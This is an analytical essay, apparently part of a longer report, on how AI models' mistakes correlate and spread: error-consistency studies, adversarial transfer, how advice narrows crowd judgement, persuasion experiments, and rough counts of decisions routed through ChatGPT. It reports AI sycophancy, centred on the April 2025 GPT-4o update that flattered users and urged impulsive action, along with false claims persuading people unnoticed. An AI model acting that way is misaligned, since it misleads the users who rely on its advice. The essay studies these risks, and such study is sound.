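*No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 1999) shows how much higher volatility can inflate measured correlation. When Hong Kong's stock market crashed in October 1997, its average correlation with 27 other markets rose from 0.20 to 0.53. The standard test found "contagion", meaning a significant increase in correlation, in 15 of them. After Forbes and Rigobon corrected for the greater volatility, the average rose only from 0.22 to 0.32, and the test found contagion in just one market, Italy.

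Their correction assumes that no unobserved shock hit several markets at once and that other markets didn't affect Hong Kong in return. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia used a more general test, with values they considered plausible for the part of Hong Kong's volatility that was specific to Hong Kong. They found contagion in five of 17 countries. The answer therefore depended on assumptions about where the shocks came from, even with plentiful daily data.

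Researchers who compare AI forecasts in a calm year and a crisis year face the same difficulty, because big surprises enlarge the part of the error that all forecasters share. The losses are just as real if the underlying link between the models' errors hasn't changed. But an institution can use calm-period data to predict roughly how its models will fail together in a crisis only if that link stays the same.

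### Image models on altered pictures

The oldest evidence comes from image-recognition networks. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 networks, all trained on ordinary photographs, with ten people on line drawings, black silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. It measured *error consistency*, or κ (kappa), which corrects for accuracy in the same way as CAPA. κ differs mainly in counting any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they aren't the same. If two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the error correlation.

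On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks' errors were more alike than people's. On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, two networks with quite different designs had a κ of 0.71. κ averaged 0.33 for two people and about 0.07 for a person and either network. A second network would have been a poor check on the first, much worse than a person.

Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier research that found extremely high similarity between networks on ordinary photographs too, so their similarity on altered pictures doesn't show that the alterations made them more alike.

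The gap in accuracy between people and networks also limits how high their κ can be. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%, so κ could not exceed about 0.56 even if a person recognised every silhouette that a network did. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low human–network consistency partly to such gaps, and the high consistency between networks to biases in how their internal signals become answers. In its own data, two networks were about as consistent as two monkeys. A shared bias of this kind still produces shared mistakes, but developers might find it easier to remove than a shared way of representing images. On a newer set of unusual images, *LAION-C* (2025) found κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and more recent models, so many of their mistakes still differed.

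In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of networks on familiar and shifted data. They measured how often two networks gave the same answer, right or wrong. On six of the eight shifts they highlight, including fog added to pictures and new satellite images, accuracy on the shifted data plotted against accuracy on the familiar data formed almost a straight line, after a standard rescaling. Agreement followed nearly the same line, so it fell as accuracy fell.

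The result is evidence against the most extreme version of the claim, in which the networks all start to give the same wrong answers. If they had, their agreement would have stayed high while their accuracy fell. The result is weaker evidence about error correlation, because two networks can fail on the same picture and give different wrong answers.

Earlier research found that two networks of the same design often agree about as often as each is right. If that holds on both old and new data, then on yes-or-no tasks the networks share about half of each one's errors. If the error rate rises from 5% on old data to 20% on new data, the correlation between their errors falls from 0.47 to 0.38.

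The pattern didn't hold for images of cancer tissue or pictures from wildlife cameras. There, neither accuracy nor agreement on familiar data predicted performance on new data well, so a hospital couldn't rely on the pattern.

### Code and forecasts

The closest test with language models comes from programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic checks. For each problem, they ran the remaining programs on ten ordinary inputs and an average of 20.6 *edge cases*, such as the largest input allowed.

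For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the inputs on which both failed, subtracted the number expected under independence, and divided by the standard deviation. This score averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures become more aligned under harder conditions.

Most of that increase seems to come from the larger number of edge cases. With T inputs, the score equals the error correlation multiplied by √(T − 1). Dividing by that factor gives correlations of roughly 0.68 on ordinary inputs and 0.77 on edge cases. If the correlation had stayed at 0.68, the extra inputs would still have raised the score to about 3.0. The conversion is approximate because the number of edge cases varied between problems, but the correlation itself appears to have risen only modestly.

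Edge cases are harder than ordinary inputs, but they are not quite new conditions. Programmers discuss them often, so the models have probably read a lot about them.

Using different models still helped on edge cases. By the same conversion, correlations were higher between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, by about 0.12 on ordinary inputs and about 0.18 on edge cases. Stronger models also had more distinctive failures, the reverse of the trend on multiple-choice tests. Over all inputs, a vote of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when the same model wrote all five.

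Error correlation doesn't always rise on harder questions. In Chen's tests of 15 models, the average error correlation was 0.46 on the easier mix of questions and 0.38 on the hard set. This pattern looks more like the last column of the table, where models make more separate mistakes.

Forecasting questions are new in a stricter sense, because nobody can have read the outcome in advance. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament that began after the models' training data ended. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those from Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more.

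Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. It used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where forecasting 50% every time scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. So models can remain usefully different on new questions, but several of the best ones didn't. These results don't show whether the models would have been less alike on familiar questions.

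In Spiro's figures, leaving out the questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training hardly changed the average error correlation. This rough comparison shows no sign of a meaningful rise on new questions, although some of the remaining questions were probably familiar too.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested an older kind of forecasting model in new conditions. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combination of models used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reduced error by 34% relative to a baseline. With 28 equally skilled, unbiased models and independent errors, the reduction would have been about 97%. The models fell into a few families, with correlations that were often above 0.95 within a family and much weaker or even negative between families. Some of the shortfall came from bias, and some of the shared error was probably unavoidable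 because nobody could have foreseen certain turns of the pandemic. There is also no calm period to compare the pandemic with.

Together, these results make it likely that correlations stay high in new conditions, but they give much weaker support to the claim that correlations rise.

### When somebody wants the models to fail

An attacker doesn't choose questions at random. In the common-shock model, a value of π of 1% means that one question in a hundred defeats every model, and an attacker who finds such a question can use it every time. The groups of three programs that Ron and colleagues tested failed on only 131 inputs in a million on average, which may be acceptable for ordinary users. But one of those inputs is all an attacker needs. (In 11,844 groups, voting left no failures at all, so some combinations would be much harder to attack.)

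Inputs made to mislead one model often mislead others too, which researchers call *transfer*. The rate varies greatly with the models and the type of attack. An average transfer rate can make a set of models look safer than it is. If each input that misleads one model has a 10% chance of misleading a second, and these chances are independent, an attacker with 20 such inputs has an 88% chance that at least one misleads both.

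A widely used model gives attackers more to gain. Suppose 1,000 firms are each worth $1,000 to an attacker, and finding a way to mislead a model costs $200,000. If all the firms use one model, a successful attack brings in $1 million. If they are spread evenly over ten models and attacks never transfer, it brings in only $100,000, so it isn't worth the cost. With a transfer rate t, the attacker expects

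$1,000,000 × (0.1 + 0.9t)

This exceeds the cost once t is above about 11%. Ten models therefore discourage this attacker only if attacks rarely transfer between them.

But a shared model is easier to defend. Its developer can fix a fault once for everyone, at least if the model runs on the developer's own servers, while ten developers would each have to find and fix it separately. A single developer could also spend as much on security as the ten together. If that made an attack ten times as expensive, an attacker would gain no more per dollar from the shared model than from one of the ten, and less if an attack on one of the ten also worked on any of the others.

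This favours a shared model if security spending keeps reducing risk at the same rate. That is doubtful, because developers tend to fix the easiest faults first. Repairs also come too late for some harms. A quick repair may matter more than the number of firms affected if somebody notices the attack within an hour and the firms can reverse the decisions, but the number of firms matters much more if the attack releases money or secrets within minutes.

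### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies gave the same language models matched sets of familiar and new questions. Annual professional exams would be a good source, because candidates' marks show how hard each question is. A researcher could choose equally hard questions from before and after the models' training cutoff, check the official answers, and give both sets to the same models. Rewriting some of the old questions with different details would help separate knowledge of the subject from memory of the answers.

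The researcher should remove the answer options, or at least rotate them, and use equal numbers of questions in both sets. Ideally, the researcher would report both the joint failure rate and the error correlation, and compare them with the results of people who took the exam. About 100 questions in each set would usually be enough to detect a rise in joint failures from 1% to 10%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 in each.

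To test correlation under hostile conditions, separate teams with equal budgets could each try to mislead a different model in a closed test. Researchers would then try every successful input on all the other models and compare the share that also mislead them with how often the same models fail together on ordinary questions. Repeating the test after each developer repairs its model would show whether the repairs stop only the attacks already found or also make new ones harder to find.

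## Do people take over the adviser's mistakes?

A mistake that every AI model makes harms a crowd's judgement only if people believe it. The harm depends on how far people change their own answers after they see the model's.

### How advice moves a crowd

Suppose a person first estimates s, then sees an adviser's answer a, and settles on

(1−w)s + wa

Here w is her *weight on advice*, which is 0 if she ignores the adviser and 1 if she copies it. An experimenter who knows her first answer, the advice and her final answer can calculate w as the distance she moved divided by the distance from her first answer to the advice. Someone who starts at 90, sees advice of 110 and settles on 95 has moved 5 out of 20, so her w is 0.25.

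If everybody uses the same w, the crowd's mean moves from c to c + w(a−c), a shift of w times the gap between the crowd and the adviser. Everyone's distance from the mean is multiplied by 1−w, so prediction diversity, which squares those distances, is multiplied by (1−w)². This is why diversity fell to a quarter of its original value when the three people who guessed 90, 105 and 120 moved halfway to their adviser's answer.

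Advice reduces diversity whether it is good or bad, but its effect on the mean depends on which side of the truth it is on. If the adviser and the crowd's mean are both too high, the mean improves only if the adviser is closer to the truth. If they err on opposite sides, the mean improves as long as the adviser's error is less than (2−w)/w times the crowd's, where w is the weight people give the advice. At w = 25%, the adviser's error can be up to seven times the crowd's, so even a poor adviser can help if it errs in the other direction. An AI model that has learned people's biases will usually err on the same side as they do.

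It doesn't take much deference to correlate people's errors. Take again the people with independent errors whose adviser is exactly as accurate as each of them. Giving its answer half the weight made their errors correlate at 0.5. For any weight w, the correlation is

ρ = w²/(w² + (1−w)²)

| Weight on advice | Diversity that remains | Error correlation ρ | Effective number of judges in an unlimited crowd |
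|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.01 | 82 |
| 25% | 56% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 75% | 6% | 0.90 | 1.1 |

All of this assumes that people form an opinion before they consult the adviser. Many people who ask an AI model a question have no answer of their own. If they accept the reply, their weight on advice is effectively 100%.

### Seeing other people's guesses

In the best-known experiments on this mechanism, the advice was other people's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's answers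 on others, and no answers on the rest.

Seeing the answers greatly reduced diversity but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. It also made the students more confident. They had some reason to be, because their average individual error must have fallen if diversity fell and the group's error didn't rise. But the group as a whole was no more reliable, so an outsider who took its new agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. The true answer was also nearer the edge of the range of guesses than before, and sometimes outside it.

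The mechanism predicts roughly this result. When the advice is the group's own average, a equals c, so the mean stays the same and only the diversity shrinks. The match isn't exact, because a few very high guesses pulled the averages up. Across all the groups, first guesses at the number of murders averaged 838, while the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by their geometric mean, which large outliers affect much less. For these first guesses, it was 174. The students' typical guess was too low and the average they saw was usually too high, which may be why the group's error fell slightly.

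*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) challenged the view that influence harms crowds. Becker (2018) describes the experiment in detail under the same title. The experiment had 1,360 participants in groups of 40, who estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food and then revised their answers twice. In 13 of the groups, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. The standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10%. In groups that saw no one else's answers, the mean didn't improve.

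The mean improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less. This held even when Becker compared people who were equally far from their neighbours' average. In the earlier example, the guesses are 90, 105 and 120, the truth is 100, and everyone sees the mean of 105. If all three people move halfway to the mean, it stays at 105. But if the person who is off by 20 moves to 110 and the person who is off by 10 moves only to 95, the mean falls to 103.3 and its squared error drops from 25 to 11. The groups in which accurate people changed their answers least also improved the most.

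Another 13 groups are closer to the case of a common adviser. In each, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, so her answer weighed heavily in what the others saw. These groups moved towards her first answer whether or not it was right. The error of the mean fell by 43% when her answer pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Nobody had told the participants that one person had so much influence, and she had no authority or expertise to persuade them with. In these groups, accurate people's tendency to stick to their answers made no significant difference to how much the group improved.

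Becker's data also give a rough estimate of w. According to his statistical model, a person whose first answer was exactly right gave about 26% of the weight to other people's answers at each revision, and less accurate people gave more. Two revisions at 26% would cut the standard deviation by 45%, close to the 43% he observed. A weight of 26% roughly matches the second row of the table. If each person consulted an AI model once and gave it only as much weight as these participants gave to anonymous strangers, a crowd of any size could be limited to the equivalent of about ten independent people.

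### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment, with its groups of 12, was too small to detect an improvement like the one he found. Another part comes from the crowd's starting point. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a mathematical model and concludes that whether influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with.

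In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) write the group's final estimate as ω times one person's first answer plus (1−ω) times the mean of everybody's. This is the weight-on-advice formula with a member of the crowd as the adviser. They also reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first answers included some extreme overestimates, and to hurt when the answers were closer to a normal distribution.

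Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90 and one guesses 1,000. The mean is 181. If one person, chosen at random, gets an extra weight of one third, nine times out of ten she guessed 90, and the group's estimate improves to 151. One time in ten she guessed 1,000, and the estimate rises to 454.

Concentrated influence therefore brings this group closer to the truth 90% of the time, and Almaatouq and colleagues measure success in their model by that kind of probability. But the expected squared error more than doubles, from 6,561 to about 14,800, because the rare failure is so large. If people's first answers are independent and come from the same distribution with a finite variance, giving extra weight to a random person always raises the expected squared error. So the result is a good reason to protect a group from wild guesses, for example by using the median, but not to let one source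 dominate it.

Unlike a random member of the crowd, an AI model may be much more accurate than the people who consult it, in which case concentrated influence helps even when measured by squared error. But these experiments show that people follow a dominant source about as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, so the group can't count on its members to filter out the mistakes.

### Persuasion and false claims

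An AI model also gives reasons for its answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well such reasons persuade people, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

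In the first experiment, the AI moved people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more, and members of the public 4.7. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

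The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

These results don't show how often people adopt an AI's mistakes, because the policy questions have no correct answers and the AI was instructed to persuade. The more relevant finding is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. These correlations don't prove that a false claim would have persuaded the same person as well as a true one, but they suggest that people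 are poor at noticing the errors of a fluent and well-informed partner.

When 2,782 participants rated their agreement again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This suggests that one conversation has little lasting influence, but it could still affect decisions people make straight afterwards, such as signing a contract or voting on a panel. Many people also consult the same AI every day, which could renew the effect.

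Persuasion also has to push people in the same direction to correlate their errors. If two rival campaigns use one model to argue opposite sides, its effects on the public partly cancel, but the effects of a mistake the model repeats in every conversation don't.

In a direct test, people would answer factual questions, see AI advice that is correct for some of them and deliberately wrong for others, and then answer again. This would give separate values of w for correct and wrong advice. If w is much lower for wrong advice, people are filtering out bad advice, and the simple formula overstates the harm. The test should also cover many questions, to show whether people who use the same model start to make mistakes on the same ones. None of the experiments described here does all of this with an AI adviser.

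### Forecasters after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for the effect outside the laboratory. He examined 179 Metaculus questions that opened before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and stayed open well into 2023. For each question, he compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether the community's forecast had moved towards the one that language models give.

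It had, with a correlation of 0.20. But both people and models tend to be closer to the truth than an old forecast, so the community could move towards the models simply by learning from the news. Spiro therefore estimated

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁(outcome − old forecast) + β₂(model's forecast − old forecast)

The second term accounts for movement towards the truth. The last term has the same form as the movement of a crowd towards its adviser, so β₂ is in effect the weight the community puts on advice. Spiro estimated β₂ at 2.3%, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are compatible with no influence.

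The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. For an 80% chance, the true weight would have had to be about 6.3%. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect a weight of 2.3%, but his standard error implies about 1,300. The interval does appear to rule out a weight near the 26% that Becker's participants gave to strangers.

Even that conclusion covers only the first two months after ChatGPT's release. Spiro also collected the AI forecasts in 2025, from later models than the one available in early 2023. If the first ChatGPT would have given different answers, the test could miss forecasters who followed it. Spiro found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts either, but each of those combines many people's forecasts, so this doesn't show whether individuals' forecasts became more alike.

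Metaculus users are also among the people least likely to adopt a model's mistakes. They enjoy forecasting, get a score for every question and can see their own record. Their combined forecast was far more accurate than any of the models Spiro tested, so following the models would have made it worse. It is also a median, so it would hardly move if a few people copied an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement usually has no track record and may never learn whether the answer was right. She also has good reason to think that the model knows more than she does, and so to give its answer a lot of weight. A finding that experts ignored a weaker adviser is little evidence of how she would respond, and perhaps not much evidence of how experts would respond now that the best AI forecasters can compete with them.

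In his last study, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of events in each. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of overestimates were strongly correlated (0.87). On technology questions, for example, both people and models overestimated by about 25 percentage points. On questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases that people already held.

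That is plausible, since models learn from what people write, but five subjects are very few. The later figures for technology and health rest on only eight and six questions, and according to a significance test, the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro also seems to have compared both periods with a single set of model biases, and about three quarters of the questions came from the earlier period. If fewer technologies than expected happened to succeed in that period, people and models would both seem to have overestimated them, and that alone would make the resemblance weaker in the later period.

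If Spiro is right, the effect of AI on a crowd will be hard to detect. When the model has the same bias as the crowd, the gap a−c is close to zero, so the mean barely moves however much weight people give to the advice. Their estimates still become less diverse, and fewer people disagree strongly enough to make others reconsider. A study that looks only for a shift in the crowd's average, as Spiro's second one does, would find no effect.

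### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 a fault in one model reached a very large number of people within two days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that on 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

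OpenAI thinks several changes combined to weaken the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The tests a model had to pass before release didn't include one for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. This is a warning against relying on users to reject a faulty adviser, because their approval helped to create this fault and then to get it through the review.

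Unlike an adviser that gives everyone the same wrong answer, a sycophantic adviser gives each person an answer close to what she already thinks. In the formula, a is then roughly equal to s for every user, so estimates barely change and the crowd keeps its diversity. Diversity may even grow if the model exaggerates what people already believe. But users lose a chance to be corrected. Someone with a bad plan who might have met an objection gets encouragement instead, and so does everyone else who consults the model.

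OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved, but not how many users received harmful advice, how many followed it or what they would have done otherwise. The number of people who used ChatGPT that week is an upper limit on how many were affected, and the true number may be far smaller. The company was in a good position to find out more because, before the release, it had given the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings and use of the product with those of other users. Asking both groups a few weeks later what they had decided and how it had turned out would have shown whether the flattery changed what they did.

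## How many consequential decisions pass through one model?

How far a shared mistake can reach depends on how many important decisions one model influences, not just on how many people use it. Nobody seems to have published a count of those decisions.

The nearest published figure to a count of consequential decisions comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The paper used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be fewer than 100,000. But this counts only conversations in which something already looked badly wrong. It leaves out the far more common case in which someone decides well because the answer happened to be right, but would have decided badly if it had been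 wrong.

We can build a rough estimate for ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, by multiplying five numbers:

decisions per day = messages per day × share seeking advice on health, money, law, work or safety × decisions per such message × share of those decisions that the answer changes or settles × share answered by one model version

An answer *changes* a decision if the person would otherwise have chosen differently. It *settles* a decision if she would otherwise have put it off or asked somebody else. If she would have done the same thing anyway, the decision doesn't count.

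### Messages and advice

The number of messages is the best-known input. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports an exact count of 2.627 billion messages a day on consumer plans in June 2025. A month later, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or 3.7 a day each. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by late September 2026. At the same rate per person, they would send 4.4 billion messages a day.

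The number of messages each person sends a day may have risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the average had risen by that much, the total would be 6.6 billion messages a day, though the hundreds of millions of new users probably hold the average down.

It is harder to say how many of these messages seek advice on something important. "Practical guidance" is the largest topic in OpenAI's data, with 28.1% of messages in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). But this category includes tutoring and creative ideas, so it is much too broad to measure this. The share also depends on whose messages researchers look at. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found only 14.7% in an Australian sample, about half OpenAI's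 global figure.

Narrower measures give lower shares:

- OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts healthcare at more than 5% of all messages.
- Chatterji and colleagues' classifier labelled 8.5% of messages, and 10.6% of work-related ones, as "making decisions and solving problems".
- Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations with Claude in March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their own life. Health, careers and personal finance made up 64% of these, or just under 4% of all conversations.

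The low value of 4% comes from Anthropic's figure. The central value of 10% is the sum of 5% for health, about 3.4% for decisions at work (10.6% of the 32.2% of messages that were work-related in September 2026), and a guess for money and law. The high value of 15% includes the full 8.5% for decisions and problem-solving, not only the part related to work. These shares are rough, because some healthcare messages are only requests for facts and some decisions at work are trivial.

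OpenAI also describes the healthcare messages as "billions" each week, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If they were 5% of all messages, even two billion a week would require a weekly total of 40 billion, more than twice the volume of July 2025. Either the share was well above 5% or the total had grown much faster than the number of users. Either would raise the estimate.

### From messages to decisions

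People often send several messages about one decision. OpenAI says that more than 40 million of its 800 million regular users ask about healthcare each day. If those users each send 3.7 messages a day and 5% of all messages are about healthcare, the people who ask about it send nearly four healthcare messages a day on average. So 100 messages cover about 27 separate problems at most, and fewer if people return to the same one on another day.

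Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask about health and wellness each week. If 40 million ask each day, the average person asks on little more than one day a week, which suggests occasional problems rather than a daily habit. Some of these people are only curious, or never act on what they read. One decision for every ten messages seems a reasonable guess, with a range from one in twenty to one in five.

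The least certain input is how often the answer makes a difference. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Experiments disagree. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide about a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI more convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ across the three conditions. Some individuals may still have changed their minds, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. By contrast, a UK AI Security Institute study cited by Anthropic found that people are very likely to adopt AI guidance, even when the stakes are high.

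Much of the influence may be reassurance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Such an answer can settle a decision, though it won't often change one. Other people have nobody else to ask, and some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. The table's values for this input, 5%, 20% and 50%, are all guesses.

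The last input is the share of messages that one model version answers. This is also a guess, because Rijo's list of the categories in OpenAI's public data includes country, age and subscription plan but not model version.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2.6 billion | 4.4 billion | 6.6 billion | Count from June 2025, then scaled up |
| Share seeking advice in the five fields | 4% | 10% | 15% | Usage studies from 2025 and 2026, partly guessed |
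| Decisions per message | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Guess, with a ceiling from health data |
| Share the answer changes or settles | 5% | 20% | 50% | Guess |
| Share answered by one version | 25% | 50% | 90% | Guess |
| **Decisions per day** | **65,000** | **4.4 million** | **89 million** | |

The high total is nearly 1,400 times the low one. The share of decisions that the answer changes or settles contributes most to this gap, because its high value is ten times its low value and no other input varies by more than a factor of four. A follow-up survey asking people what they did after getting advice could therefore narrow the range considerably, but a better count of messages would hardly help.

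The five inputs are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. Suppose each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, each estimate is roughly as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, and the errors in the five inputs are independent. Some of the errors then cancel, as they do when a crowd's estimates are averaged, and the 80% range for the total is about 400,000 to 13 million, which still spans a factor of about 30.

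Across all versions of ChatGPT, an answer would change or settle one of the average weekly user's decisions about once in 13 years in the low case, three times a year in the central case and 30 times a year in the high case. The low case is hard to believe, because 45% of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week. But these were keen users, 43% of whom used chatbots several times a day, so 30 times a year is probably too high an average for 1.2 billion people.

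### What makes a decision consequential?

The table counts every decision in the five fields, even which brand of plaster to buy. It is more useful to count only *consequential* decisions, those where a mistake would lead to at least a day's lost pay, a day of illness or a day's work to put things right. Stricter definitions are possible, and the next table applies several to the central estimate. The shares are again guesses, because none of the usage studies sorts decisions by how much harm a mistake would do.

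| Definition | Share of decisions in the five fields | Decisions per day, one version |
|---|---|---|
| Any decision in the five fields | 100% | 4.4 million |
| A mistake would cost at least a day | 30% | 1.3 million |
| A mistake would cost at least a month's pay or lasting harm to health | 3% | 130,000 |
| A mistake could kill somebody or cost them their home | 0.1% | 4,400 |

Changing the definition moves the total by a factor of 1,000, nearly as much as all the uncertainty in the inputs combined. Two people who agree on every fact about how people use ChatGPT could still give very different totals if one counts questions about sore throats and the other counts only emergencies such as strokes. OpenAI describes one such emergency, in which a woman in San Francisco had a mother in Indonesia who had suddenly lost vision. ChatGPT warned that this could be a hypertensive crisis and possibly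 a stroke, and the mother went to hospital.

### What counts as one model?

The estimate counts a single model version, but a product can use several at once, for example by sending simple requests to a small model and difficult ones to a larger one. Chatterji and colleagues list six models that ChatGPT has used since its launch. They add that OpenAI occasionally updates a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the standing instructions it gets with every request, so a model may change while its name stays the same.

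A bad update to one version of the product affects only the people whose requests go to that version. A fault in standing instructions that all the versions share can affect everybody, so the estimate should then use 100% instead of one version's share. In the central case, that doubles the count from 4.4 million decisions a day to 8.8 million.

A provider's models also reach people through other companies' products. More than a billion active users and more than two million businesses were using OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. Oracle Clinical Assist, for example, is built on OpenAI's models, and a doctor in rural Montana uses it to draft notes of patients' visits. A patient who checks ChatGPT's answer against another company's medical app may unknowingly be asking the same model again.

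Market share doesn't measure how much depends on one model. ChatGPT has about 78% of the worldwide chatbot market by web traffic, according to a figure from the web analytics company StatCounter cited by the software vendor Panto. That figure excludes products that use a model under another company's name. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, but one business customer can represent thousands of people.

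Even models from different companies may make the same mistake. Suppose one version answers a share s of the decisions, and the other models would repeat a given error of its with probability r. The share exposed to the error is then

s + (1 − s)r

On yes-or-no questions, two models that err like the two reviewers earlier (each wrong 10% of the time, with ρ at 0.5) have an r of 55%. If s is 50%, the exposed share is about 78%. Dividing people equally between the two models would therefore protect only 22% from a typical mistake by either model, instead of 50%. This applies to mistakes that models pick up from similar training. An accident in one company's update, such as GPT-4o's in April 2025, wouldn't normally spread to other companies' models.

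### Institutions and automated agents

These estimates assume that a person asks for advice and then decides. An institution may instead write one instruction and have a model apply it to every case. If an insurer uses a model to sort 5,000 claims a day, one badly worded sentence in the instruction can affect all of them. If nobody reviews the results, the model decides every case, so the 20% in the central estimate becomes 100%.

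OpenAI's usage data mostly misses the decisions businesses make with models. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage and, according to OpenAI, probably underrepresents business and technical use. If 1% of the two million businesses each used a model to decide 100 cases a day, that would add two million decisions a day, nearly half the central estimate for people using ChatGPT. The 1% and the 100 cases are invented for illustration, and most of those businesses may use the models only for writing and programming. Still, even a small fraction of business customers could add substantially to the number of decisions from a billion individuals.

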